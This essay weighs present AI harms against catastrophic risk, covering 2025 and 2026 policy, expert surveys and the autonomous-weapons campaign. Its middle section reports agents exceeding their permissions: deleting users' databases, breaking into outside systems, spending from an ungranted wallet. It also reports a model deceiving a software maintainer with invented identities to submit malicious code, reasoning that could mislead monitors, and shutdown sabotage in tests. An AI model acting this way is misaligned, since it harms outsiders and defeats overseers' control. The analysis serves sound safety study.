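In 2024, California lawmakers passed more bills on present harms than on catastrophic risk. Alex Hanna complained that SB 1047, the vetoed bill on catastrophic risk, crowded out other bills. That complaint has some support, since a bill on discrimination by automated decision systems died in the same session. In the fall of 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on both concerns within about two weeks. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious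 incidents. SB 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts. Both took effect in January 2026.

Newsom also vetoed a bill that year that would have limited employers' use of automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. He gave much the same reason as for SB 1047, that the bill would burden businesses too much. In California, at least, bills on present harms and bills on catastrophic risk seem to have failed more often because of this objection than because they competed with each other.

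### When extinction fell out of favor

In early 2025 political interest in existential risk dropped sharply. If it had been holding back work on present harms, they should have gained.

The third summit in the series Britain began took place in Paris that February. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI safety, described it in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI. The opening speaker told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction, and Vice President JD Vance said, "I am not here to talk about AI safety". Companies and researchers presented their safety work in hotels around the city, and the organizers put discussion of a major international report on AI safety in a back room.

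Ó hÉigeartaigh found discussion of present harms "notably muted" as well. He has an obvious interest in the fate of safety work, but a critic from the other side, Amnesty International's senior director of research and policy, made a similar observation. Writing in The Wire, the director complained that President Macron's opening speech never acknowledged the harm AI does to human rights. Macron had talked about investment and announced €109 billion for France. The director blamed "existential doomsday narratives" for crowding out human rights at the earlier summits and national ambition for doing so in Paris. RUSI also cites a Times report that the United States had insisted on keeping existential risk, the environmental effects of AI, and the United Nations out of the closing statement.

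The pattern went beyond the summit. The European Commission dropped its planned AI liability rules, which would have most helped people AI had already injured. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he ended its provisions on discrimination as well as those on dangerous models.

A government that loses interest in the risk of extinction does not automatically turn to present harms such as wrongful arrests. This counts against the simplest form of the distraction argument, that attention taken from one concern goes to the other. It does not fully refute the argument, because the mood in 2025 had turned against regulating AI at all, which would hurt both concerns even if they normally competed. Separating the two effects would require a government that stopped worrying about extinction but still wanted to regulate AI, and no government at the Paris summit seems to have fitted that description.

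Although his 2019 article was about bridging the two concerns, Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against combining extreme risks and social harms at the next summit, in India. He thought this would increase tension between the two communities and produce weak results on both issues. He wanted separate processes, with the one on extreme risks kept narrow enough for the US government to accept.

Britain had already begun to separate work on present harms from work on future risks. Three days after the Paris summit ended, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to The Independent, when Rishi Sunak set up the institute in 2023, he said it would study risks from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government said the renamed institute would "not focus on bias or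 freedom of speech". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Independent he was worried by the change, in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

Ten days later, in the statement *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that danger might come "from the models themselves" and that the institute would be critical to dealing with it. The institute therefore kept its research on loss of control when it changed its name, but dropped bias. Yet it also gained a team to work on crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images, which are documented harms with identifiable victims. The government dropped the part of the agenda that was politically awkward, particularly with an American administration hostile to anything that resembled diversity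 policy.

Kyle told Parliament that his department would deal with bias elsewhere. His first example was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a £400,000 competition that the Lords had heard about a year earlier.

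## Is the feared behavior still speculative?

In 2023, people who feared an AI takeover had few examples of AI misbehavior to cite, and argued mostly from principle that a capable system with a goal would take what it needed, deceive anyone in its way and resist shutdown. By December 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had done some of these things to real people and organizations. The table lists the most realistic setting in which anyone has reported each behavior.

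| Feared behavior | Most realistic setting so far | Known damage |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying data without permission | Ordinary use by customers | Lost files and databases |
| Entering systems or spending money without permission | Agents run by AI companies on the live internet | Break-ins at companies and government websites |
| Deceiving strangers to finish a task | A government test on the live internet | None found |
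| Sabotaging shutdown | Tests built to look for it | None |
| Permanent loss of control | Not observed | |
| Deaths on a catastrophic scale | Not observed | |

The more a behavior resembles a takeover, the less realistic the setting in which people have seen it.

### Damage in ordinary use

In July 2026, OpenAI customers reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had deleted their files, and sometimes entire databases, without their consent. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classes this as an "incident", meaning the harm has happened. Ten months earlier, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had found that models could hide their aims during safety tests. OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) classes that finding only as a "hazard", because nobody had reported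 harm. Software writes these entries, and they aren't the OECD's official view, but the two labels match the skeptics' distinction between known harms and speculative ones.

Deleting a customer's database is a known harm, but it is less clear whether it is the behavior people feared. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* says that people use "misalignment" for ordinary errors as well as for strategic attempts to get around oversight. A model that misunderstands its permissions is closer to making an error. The customer loses the data either way, but the difference matters for predicting future harms, since errors should become rarer as models improve, while a more capable model would be better at getting around oversight.

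Outsiders know little about how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, leaving out tests designed to provoke misbehavior, and METR believes most of the cases happened during real use. But 21 of the 24 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and the other three from an OpenAI blog post, and the sources often give very little detail. A company that publishes more will look worse in such a list, so the list can show that such incidents happen but not which company's models are safest.

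### Agents that reached outsiders

During training or testing at AI companies, several agents got into other people's systems. The break-in at Hugging Face in July happened during an internal evaluation at OpenAI. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) also lists Modal among the affected companies.

In September outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Fortune (2026) reported that agents also made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help one another with their tasks. OpenAI admitted that it had not told the public about the German wiki. In a statement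 carried in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had long treated misalignment as largely a research question, but that in 2026 "we've started to see misalignment cause new types of real-world impact."

By mid-October OpenAI had published reports on 19 cases. Most happened in May or June, and the company did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one case a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused its request. In another, a model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Both models wrote down doubts about whether their actions were permitted or ethical, then went ahead. Yoshua Bengio suspects that training encouraged this kind of conduct in OpenAI's agents.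 If an automated grader misses a model's cheating, the model still gets its reward and becomes more likely to cheat again. The grader in the hospital case, itself an AI model, did not consistently flag the behavior.

The Australian government itself announced the most politically damaging case, in which an OpenAI agent broke into a portal with statistics on health spending and drug subsidies under Medicare, the national health insurance program. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, dates the breach to June and reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates it to July 18. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive". Officials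 closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. OpenAI had reported the breach on September 10 by emailing a department's general address.

Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems in four tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet. A model in that position might reasonably mistake a real company for part of the exercise, so these cases are stronger evidence of careless testing than of a willingness to harm people.

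Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records of its models' work in tests and training, and found no other case as severe. Dividing the four cases by 481 million would not give a meaningful failure rate, because in most of those records the model probably had no way to reach an outsider. A first pass flagged only 9.2 million records for signs of internet access. An earlier, much smaller search had also missed one of the four cases.

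### The British test in July

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times that month with seven models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

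In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly used software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that deception in pursuit of a goal, "until recently, had been largely theoretical". Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic also judged the model's behavior severe.

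The institute had made such behavior easier. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off safety filters that the public versions have. It had not told the agents to leave strangers alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. The mistake can't explain all the rule-breaking, because agents also broke the rules in some runs with the correct instructions. Still, the exercise does not show how often a customer's agent would do anything like this.

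A more charitable explanation is that Mythos 5 mistook its target for a character in the exercise, since it had called the people it was attacking "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the episode in a simulation with no internet connection. They started from the model's own summary of its work, just before it submitted the malicious code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise, then let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person.

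With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was outside the rules. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers then added a section that said DO NOT ATTACK, the model attacked in three of 25 replays. A plain prohibition therefore worked much better than evidence from which the model could have drawn the same conclusion.

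The model's arguments that the maintainer was not real were often bad. It sometimes cited dates in 2026 as a sign of an artificial environment, although it came into use in June 2026. All the plainly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the model finish its task. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewards it, but they could not check because they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. If they are right, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning could miss an attack because the reasoning would describe the attack as harmless.

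Mythos 5 was the worst of the seven models compared, but five others also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, never attacked. The number of models that clearly contradicted themselves depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the contradiction in just three models.

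### What a simulation can show

The good behavior of Opus 5.5 is hard to interpret because its written reasoning more often included the possibility that someone was testing its alignment, and models that notice this generally don't attack. It might attack when it believes nobody is checking. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison because it recognized simulations too often for them to trust the results.

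Skeptics could use the same problem to dismiss the bad behavior, since a model that thinks its victims are fictional has not shown that it would hurt real people. That would be a good argument if models could reliably tell real situations from fictional ones, but the people Mythos 5 attacked in July were real, and OpenAI has found models stating that they are in a simulation in 0.76 percent of its internal deployment traffic. A model that mistakes real work for a game could do anything there that it does in games.

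Simulations are also the only source of evidence on some fears. In 2025 Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 test runs, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. This resembles the resistance to correction in the takeover scenario. It shows that a model can behave this way without anyone giving it a survival instinct, which Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador had thought it would need. But the tests don't establish that a model would try this in an office or a power station, or that it would succeed.

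### Evidence on the other side

Tests have given less support to some fears, such as the fear that AI could help an amateur make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, reports a randomized trial on a related question. In the trial, 153 novices tried a core set of laboratory tasks. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed the tasks.

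This is better evidence than a written test of what a model knows about biology, because the participants had to do the work. But a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, the models it used are now well out of date, and it can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist. Skeptics have good reason to cite it against claims of danger that rest only on a model's exam results, but it is a weaker reason to ignore the danger from later models.

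In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR's review supports the skeptics on the size of the risk in summer 2026, but not on the reason for it. If a model is safe because it can't do enough damage, each more capable model needs a new assessment, and capabilities have kept growing. The review also doesn't support skeptics who say alignment problems are easy to fix.

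### Loss of control or negligence

David Krueger, one of the researchers on Senator Sanders's panel, argued in Fortune in March 2026 that the behavior of AI agents showed early forms of loss of control. The summer's incidents, which became public later, seem to strengthen his case. Agents broke into outsiders' systems, which nobody had intended, although some had been told to attack simulated systems. Agents also helped one another, and several companies did not know what their own models were doing.

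None of these incidents was a loss of control in the strict sense. UK AISI stopped every run within an hour of its first alert. The clearer failure was in supervision. The model that spent money from someone else's wallet did so on June 26, but OpenAI did not discover it until September. The company could presumably have stopped the model at any time, but until then it did not know it had a reason to.

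The incidents also fit a reading closer to the skeptics' view, in which companies carelessly ran defective products and should be held responsible for the results. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the companies blamed much of the trouble on small operational mistakes and on tasks that were too hard or impossible. Their explanation helps the skeptics' case, since giving an agent an impossible task and giving it an open internet connection are both avoidable decisions.

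Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended a year earlier that a program have access only to what its task requires. OpenAI has since cut its models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and UK AISI now wants its staff to justify internet access each time. In Australia, an official inquiry will examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to ABC News. This fits the position of Timnit Gebru and her co-authors that accountability lies with the builders of AI systems, not with the systems themselves.

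The skeptics can add that the incidents are not known to have done much damage to people. Nobody has reported that the Medicare breach harmed any patients, while the Dutch benefits scandal ruined thousands of families with much simpler technology. Someone who ranks problems by the harm already done would still put benefits systems well ahead of rogue agents.

It would be harder to argue that reports of the incidents are advertising for the companies, because much of the publicity came from others. A government institute disclosed the British incident, independent researchers exposed the posts on the German wiki, and Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare breach.

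The two readings differ mainly in what they imply will happen next. If the main cause was carelessness, incidents should become rare as companies restrict access and watch their agents more closely, even while the models improve. If Krueger is right, better models will get around the restrictions or misuse access they legitimately have. Cutting off the internet is also easier in a test than in a product, because customers want agents to work on their files and databases, which is where GPT-5.6 Sol did its damage.

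UK AISI accepts parts of both readings. It blames its own choices for enabling the behavior but also warns that such behavior could become more common as models become more capable. A regulator could act on the negligence now without deciding whether the incidents will lead to something worse.

### What nobody has observed

There are now documented cases of AI entering computer systems without permission and deceiving strangers, both of which were once speculative. Frederike Kaltheuner's 2023 warning about chatbots and people in distress also went from forecast to documented harm within a few years.

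No AI system has permanently escaped human control or caused deaths on a catastrophic scale. Catastrophic misalignment is still speculative by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, because nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. The incidents show that agents can carry out separate parts of a takeover, often clumsily. They don't show that an agent could combine those parts and keep going against people who had noticed and were trying to stop it. In July, a single maintainer stopped Mythos 5's most serious attempt by refusing a suspicious piece of code, though UK AISI warned that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

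## How much evidence a risk needs before it earns priority

Human Rights Watch once asked governments to act on a danger that nobody had documented. *Losing Humanity*, which it published with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic in November 2012, called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons, which would choose targets and fire on them without human intervention. These weapons "do not yet exist," Human Rights Watch wrote in announcing the report, and many experts expected them in 20 to 30 years. Steve Goose, who directed its arms division, wanted governments to act "before killer robots cross the line from science fiction to feasibility." Critics of the AI extinction warnings, by contrast, later used "science fiction" as a reason to set a danger aside.

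### A campaign against future weapons

In 2014, Goose argued in the journal Ethik und Militär that nobody could prove whether a machine would ever distinguish soldiers from civilians as the laws of war require. Goose relied on the precautionary principle, under which a party that wants to do something potentially harmful has to show that it is safe. By this reasoning, governments did not need scientific certainty before banning the weapons, and it would be "irresponsible" to wait for the harm.

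Governments set a precedent in 1995 when they banned blinding laser weapons, which the United States and China had built as prototypes but no army had fielded. In its report *Heed the Call*, Human Rights Watch (2018) attributed the ban largely to concerns under the Martens Clause, a provision of the Geneva Conventions. Under the clause, governments are to judge a new weapon that no treaty covers by the "principles of humanity" and the public conscience.

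Support grew over the next decade. In 2018, 26 countries wanted a ban. In December 2023, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, with 152 votes in favor, according to Global Issues' *Killer Robots* (2025). Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) counts at least 129 countries that want a binding treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It argues that the weapons would violate six rights and principles, including the rights to life and to a remedy.

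Some of the weapons already existed by June 2026, when a Human Rights Watch briefing named several that use AI in critical functions, including Ukraine's Saker Scout and Russia's Zala Lancet. An Amnesty program director called such weapons "no longer a hypothetical future threat" in Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026). But activists say armed drones that strike on their own have appeared in a few conflict zones and are not widespread, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports.

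Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Conventional Weapons, where any country can block a decision. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 states supported a binding agreement midway through a conference in Geneva in November 2026. But Russia rejected the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which also warns of extinction, criticized the outcome alongside the human rights campaigners.

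Human Rights Watch's warning has held up well, since weapons of this kind reached the battlefield sooner than many experts predicted. Yet 14 years after the warning, there is still no treaty. Goose said in 2012 that countries would become harder to persuade as they invested more in the technology, and the major military powers have since invested heavily. The laser ban succeeded while the lasers were still prototypes. This history favors acting early, though an early warning may achieve little when powerful countries expect to gain from what it warns about.

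### Killer robots and extinction compared

People who fear extinction from AI could cite the campaign against killer robots as a precedent. Skeptics could answer that in 2012 these weapons had visible precursors, a clear definition, known makers and a body of law that applied to them.

People warning about fully autonomous weapons in 2012 could point to existing precursors. South Korea already had a sentry robot, the SGR-1, and the United States was developing a pilotless combat aircraft, the X-47B. It was easy to see how a military might get from these to a fully autonomous weapon, because one of the main steps was to remove the person who approved the shot. An AI takeover had no comparable precursors in 2012. It has some now, since AI agents broke into outside systems and deceived strangers in 2026, but a takeover would require much more, and nobody knows exactly what.

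Defining autonomous weapons as those that fire without human approval has turned out to be less helpful than it seemed, because the definition leaves out AI that only suggests targets to an officer, who may approve them within seconds. In its June 2026 briefing, Human Rights Watch warned that treating AI as a single weapon "to be defined and regulated in isolation" misunderstands it, and asked for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. *A Hazard to Human Rights* likewise proposes a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, so that the treaty would cover technologies nobody has foreseen. A law on loss of control could also regulate conduct, for instance by requiring developers to be able to shut down any system they run. Compliance would be harder to check, though, because an inspector can more easily find out whether a soldier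 has to approve a shot than whether a model would resist correction.

The developers are known in both cases, so this doesn't distinguish the two. In 2012 Human Rights Watch listed seven countries that were developing or deploying precursors to fully autonomous weapons, and the most capable AI models come from an even smaller group of well-known companies.

Existing law helped the campaign because it supplied tests that Human Rights Watch expected the weapons to fail. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. No equally specific rule sets how certain an AI company must be that it can correct a model. But the right to life is broad, and the UN Human Rights Committee has said that autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgment should not be developed unless their use conforms with it. Someone worried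 about an AI takeover could ask for the same rule for advanced AI. The June briefing goes further and argues that a military cannot lawfully use a system whose effects it cannot anticipate, even if no civilian gets hurt.

A more important difference is that much of the campaign's case does not depend on a forecast. Goose thought the most powerful objection might be the moral one, that machines should not decide who lives and dies. That objection applies even to a weapon that never misses. The case for preventing extinction has no equivalent, because it gives no reason to stop a system that will never harm anyone. A rights advocate can therefore support the weapons ban and doubt the extinction warnings without contradiction. But Human Rights Watch also predicted civilian deaths, and asked governments to act on that prediction before anyone could test it.

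The campaign also asked for a ban that would sacrifice fairly little. Goose wanted to ban only research that was aimed at fully autonomous weapons or had no other use, and left the rest of military robotics alone. Halting the development of general-purpose AI would also stop medicines and software that people want. It is reasonable to require more evidence for a measure that sacrifices more, so the evidence a risk needs depends on the measure proposed.

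### Arguments that lose their "if"

In "If and Then" (*NanoEthics*, 2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann of the Technical University of Darmstadt criticized the arguments of both supporters and opponents of using nanotechnology to enhance human beings. A typical argument begins by supposing that people might someday connect their brains directly to computers, and ends by urging society to decide now who may do so. It drops the "if" and treats a mere possibility as a fact that demands action. Nordmann objected because people have a limited supply of ethical concern, and imagined futures were using up some of what real developments needed. His objection is an early version of the distraction argument, aimed at philosophers instead of technology companies.

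Some writing about superintelligence goes from "if AI becomes far more intelligent than people, it might escape their control" to "governments must act now." That conclusion does not follow without some reason to think AI will become that intelligent and a reason why acting later would be worse.

Each "if" also lowers the probability that the whole argument holds. If an argument needs five steps, and each is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 33 percent. At 50 percent per step, it is about 3 percent. A writer who finds every step plausible can easily overlook this. But Huw Price considers even a chance of extinction far below 3 percent too large to ignore. Nordmann's critique therefore gives good reason to doubt that a takeover is certain, but little reason to dismiss the risk.

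Rebecca Roache replied in the same journal in 2008, in "Ethics, Speculation, and Values". She had a professional interest in the subject because she worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom directed. She argued that ethicists who avoided speculation would have no guidance to offer while scientists were still deciding what to build, and would have to give up some of their most important work. She thought ethicists should concentrate on whatever matters most, speculative or not.

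Roache is right that guidance often has to come before the technology, as the laser ban did. Her answer is less helpful for setting priorities, because a scenario's importance depends partly on its likelihood. *Losing Humanity* is a good model here. Human Rights Watch made clear that the risk was still hypothetical by saying that the weapons did not exist, reporting when experts expected them, and naming existing precursors.

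### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and about 30 countries support, calls the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". The February 2026 edition says AI's abilities are growing quickly while evidence about its risks comes in slowly. Governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work and are hard to remove, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may happen before they act.

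AI companies have already faced the dilemma. In the November 2025 update to that report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody had documented such a harm or shown that the models could cause it. Judging by the later randomized trial with novices, the safeguards may have been unnecessary against amateurs. If so, the mistake seems acceptable, because the companies could still sell their models.

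A related dispute concerns "evidence-based AI policy", a phrase that became common during the fight over California's SB 1047. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticize how people use the phrase. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. Companies choose what to disclose about their own products, and researchers find familiar, countable harms easier to measure than new or diffuse ones. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence.

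Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell want governments to start with rules that produce evidence. They list 15 goals, including registers of advanced models, independent assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections. A company that had to report incidents could no longer benefit from the public not knowing about them.

Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors, among them Arvind Narayanan, defended evidence-based policy in *Science* in July 2025. They also want governments to do more than wait for studies, and recommend encouraging companies to test models before release and publish more about their safety practices, monitoring harms after release, and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws. Their proposals overlap a great deal with those of Casper and his co-authors, but Casper's group worries more that demands for proof will become an excuse for delay, while Bommasani and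 colleagues want to make sure that credible evidence guides whatever governments do.

Both lists would also help Human Rights Watch, which could not calculate how many Jordanian families Takaful had wrongly refused, because the agency would not publish its formula. Mandatory disclosure rules impose little burden, so governments can justify them on modest evidence for known harms and speculative risks alike. But they don't remove the dilemma. Incident reports can show that agents break into other people's systems but not whether a later model could take over, so a government considering a ban would still have to make a judgment.

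### Probabilities without a track record

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against relying on experts' estimates of existential risk in "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", a 2024 essay in their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*. They describe three ways to estimate a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car crashes, but there are no past AI extinctions to count. The second is to calculate from theory, as astronomers do when they use the laws of physics to predict an asteroid's path, but no comparable theory predicts what advanced AI will do. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork expressed as a number.

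People can earn trust in their judgment by making many forecasts that turn out well, but this works badly for rare events, because a forecaster could have an excellent record and still be badly wrong about disasters. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a disaster has a 0.1 percent chance of happening. Someone who says 1 percent exaggerates the risk tenfold, but on average scores only about 0.00008 worse than someone who gives the correct figure. Someone who says a fair coin has a 60 percent chance of landing heads scores 0.01 worse on average, a penalty over 100 times as large.

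The estimates also differ. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an unusually good record on short-term questions, gave 0.38 percent, and months of discussion barely narrowed the gap.

Survey estimates of AI risk also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, and their median answer was 5 percent. It asked others for the chance of the same outcome from one particular cause, people's inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10 percent. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because the first covers every cause. Bengio relies on a survey figure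 of this kind when he responds to the Pascal's mugging objection by saying that researchers' estimates are far from tiny.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of estimates of existential risk from AI, because the people affected could reasonably reject those estimates. This argument is persuasive against a policy justified only by an estimate of 5 percent, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Yann LeCun's estimate of effectively zero has no better track record than a high estimate. Governments also prepare for nuclear war without a reliable estimate of its probability.

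### What experts said when asked

Surveys can still show what experts believe and why they differ. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists.

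Respondents tended to fall into two groups, those who saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off and those who expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own. The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each of four statements, and each group's average rating from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
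|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far off to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People can always turn off AI that misbehaves | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The first two percentages add up to more than 100, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Agreeing with both is sensible, because people can exaggerate a risk that still deserves research.

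The difference between the groups is less certain than it appears. Every average for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship where Field worked. People with strong views may also have been more willing to respond.

Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument about instrumental goals. Field suggests that explaining such concepts should come first. But people who find a takeover implausible may know less because they have little reason to read about it. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

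*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, in which 272 experts compared 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers.

When experts each picked the three risks that worried them most over the next five years, only 26.8 percent chose the top risk, AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5 percent. The centralization of power followed with 23.5 percent, then disinformation with 22.1 percent, and dangerous AI capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality with 21.6 percent each. The experts therefore didn't agree on a top priority, and their leading concerns included both known harms, such as disinformation, and speculative ones, such as an AI-designed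 weapon that causes mass deaths.

The same experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no new measures. They gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance. Even with practical and affordable precautions, they put every risk above 5 percent. If the risks were independent, 5 percent each would imply a 71 percent chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues did not assess the combined chance, and they caution that catastrophes are probably correlated.

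These figures estimate the risk of catastrophe, not extinction. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion, or comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy. Experts rated the severity only of risks within their own expertise, and people may specialize in a danger because they already think it is serious. Forecasting tournaments that used much stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. Saeri and colleagues describe their numbers as a summary of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

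The severity scale also covered deaths, financial losses, and harms to human and civil rights, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the same level may not mean equally serious harm in each area. The experts assigned responsibility mainly to AI developers and governments, and judged users and the affected public most vulnerable, which is close to what human rights groups have argued.

### Forecasts and values

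*Why They Disagree*, a study first released in December 2025 and revised the following September, examined what experts say instead of polling them. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast and sort each premise into one of five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments from different speakers to find where they conflicted.

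The two sides of the existential risk debate rarely disagreed about current facts and differed mainly over forecasts and causes. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 percent, both considered extinction unacceptable and agreed about the present state of the technology. They disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

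The method supports this finding only for the arguments in that podcast, which leans toward science and technology. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise the speaker never stated, so the language models had to infer it. Two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers. The finding is still plausible because an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months also traced much of their disagreement to forecasts and causes.

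If it is right, new incidents will change few minds by themselves. Evidence on whether misbehavior grows or shrinks as models improve would be more useful.

Human rights advocates and people who fear extinction disagree only partly about forecasts. Koçak and colleagues examined arguments about AI companions and found that values and definitions played a much larger role than forecasts. The same may be true of Frederike Kaltheuner's question, "Whose extinction?" Someone could accept a 5 percent chance of extinction and still think that a government owes help first to the people its own systems have already harmed, and better forecasts would not prove that person wrong.
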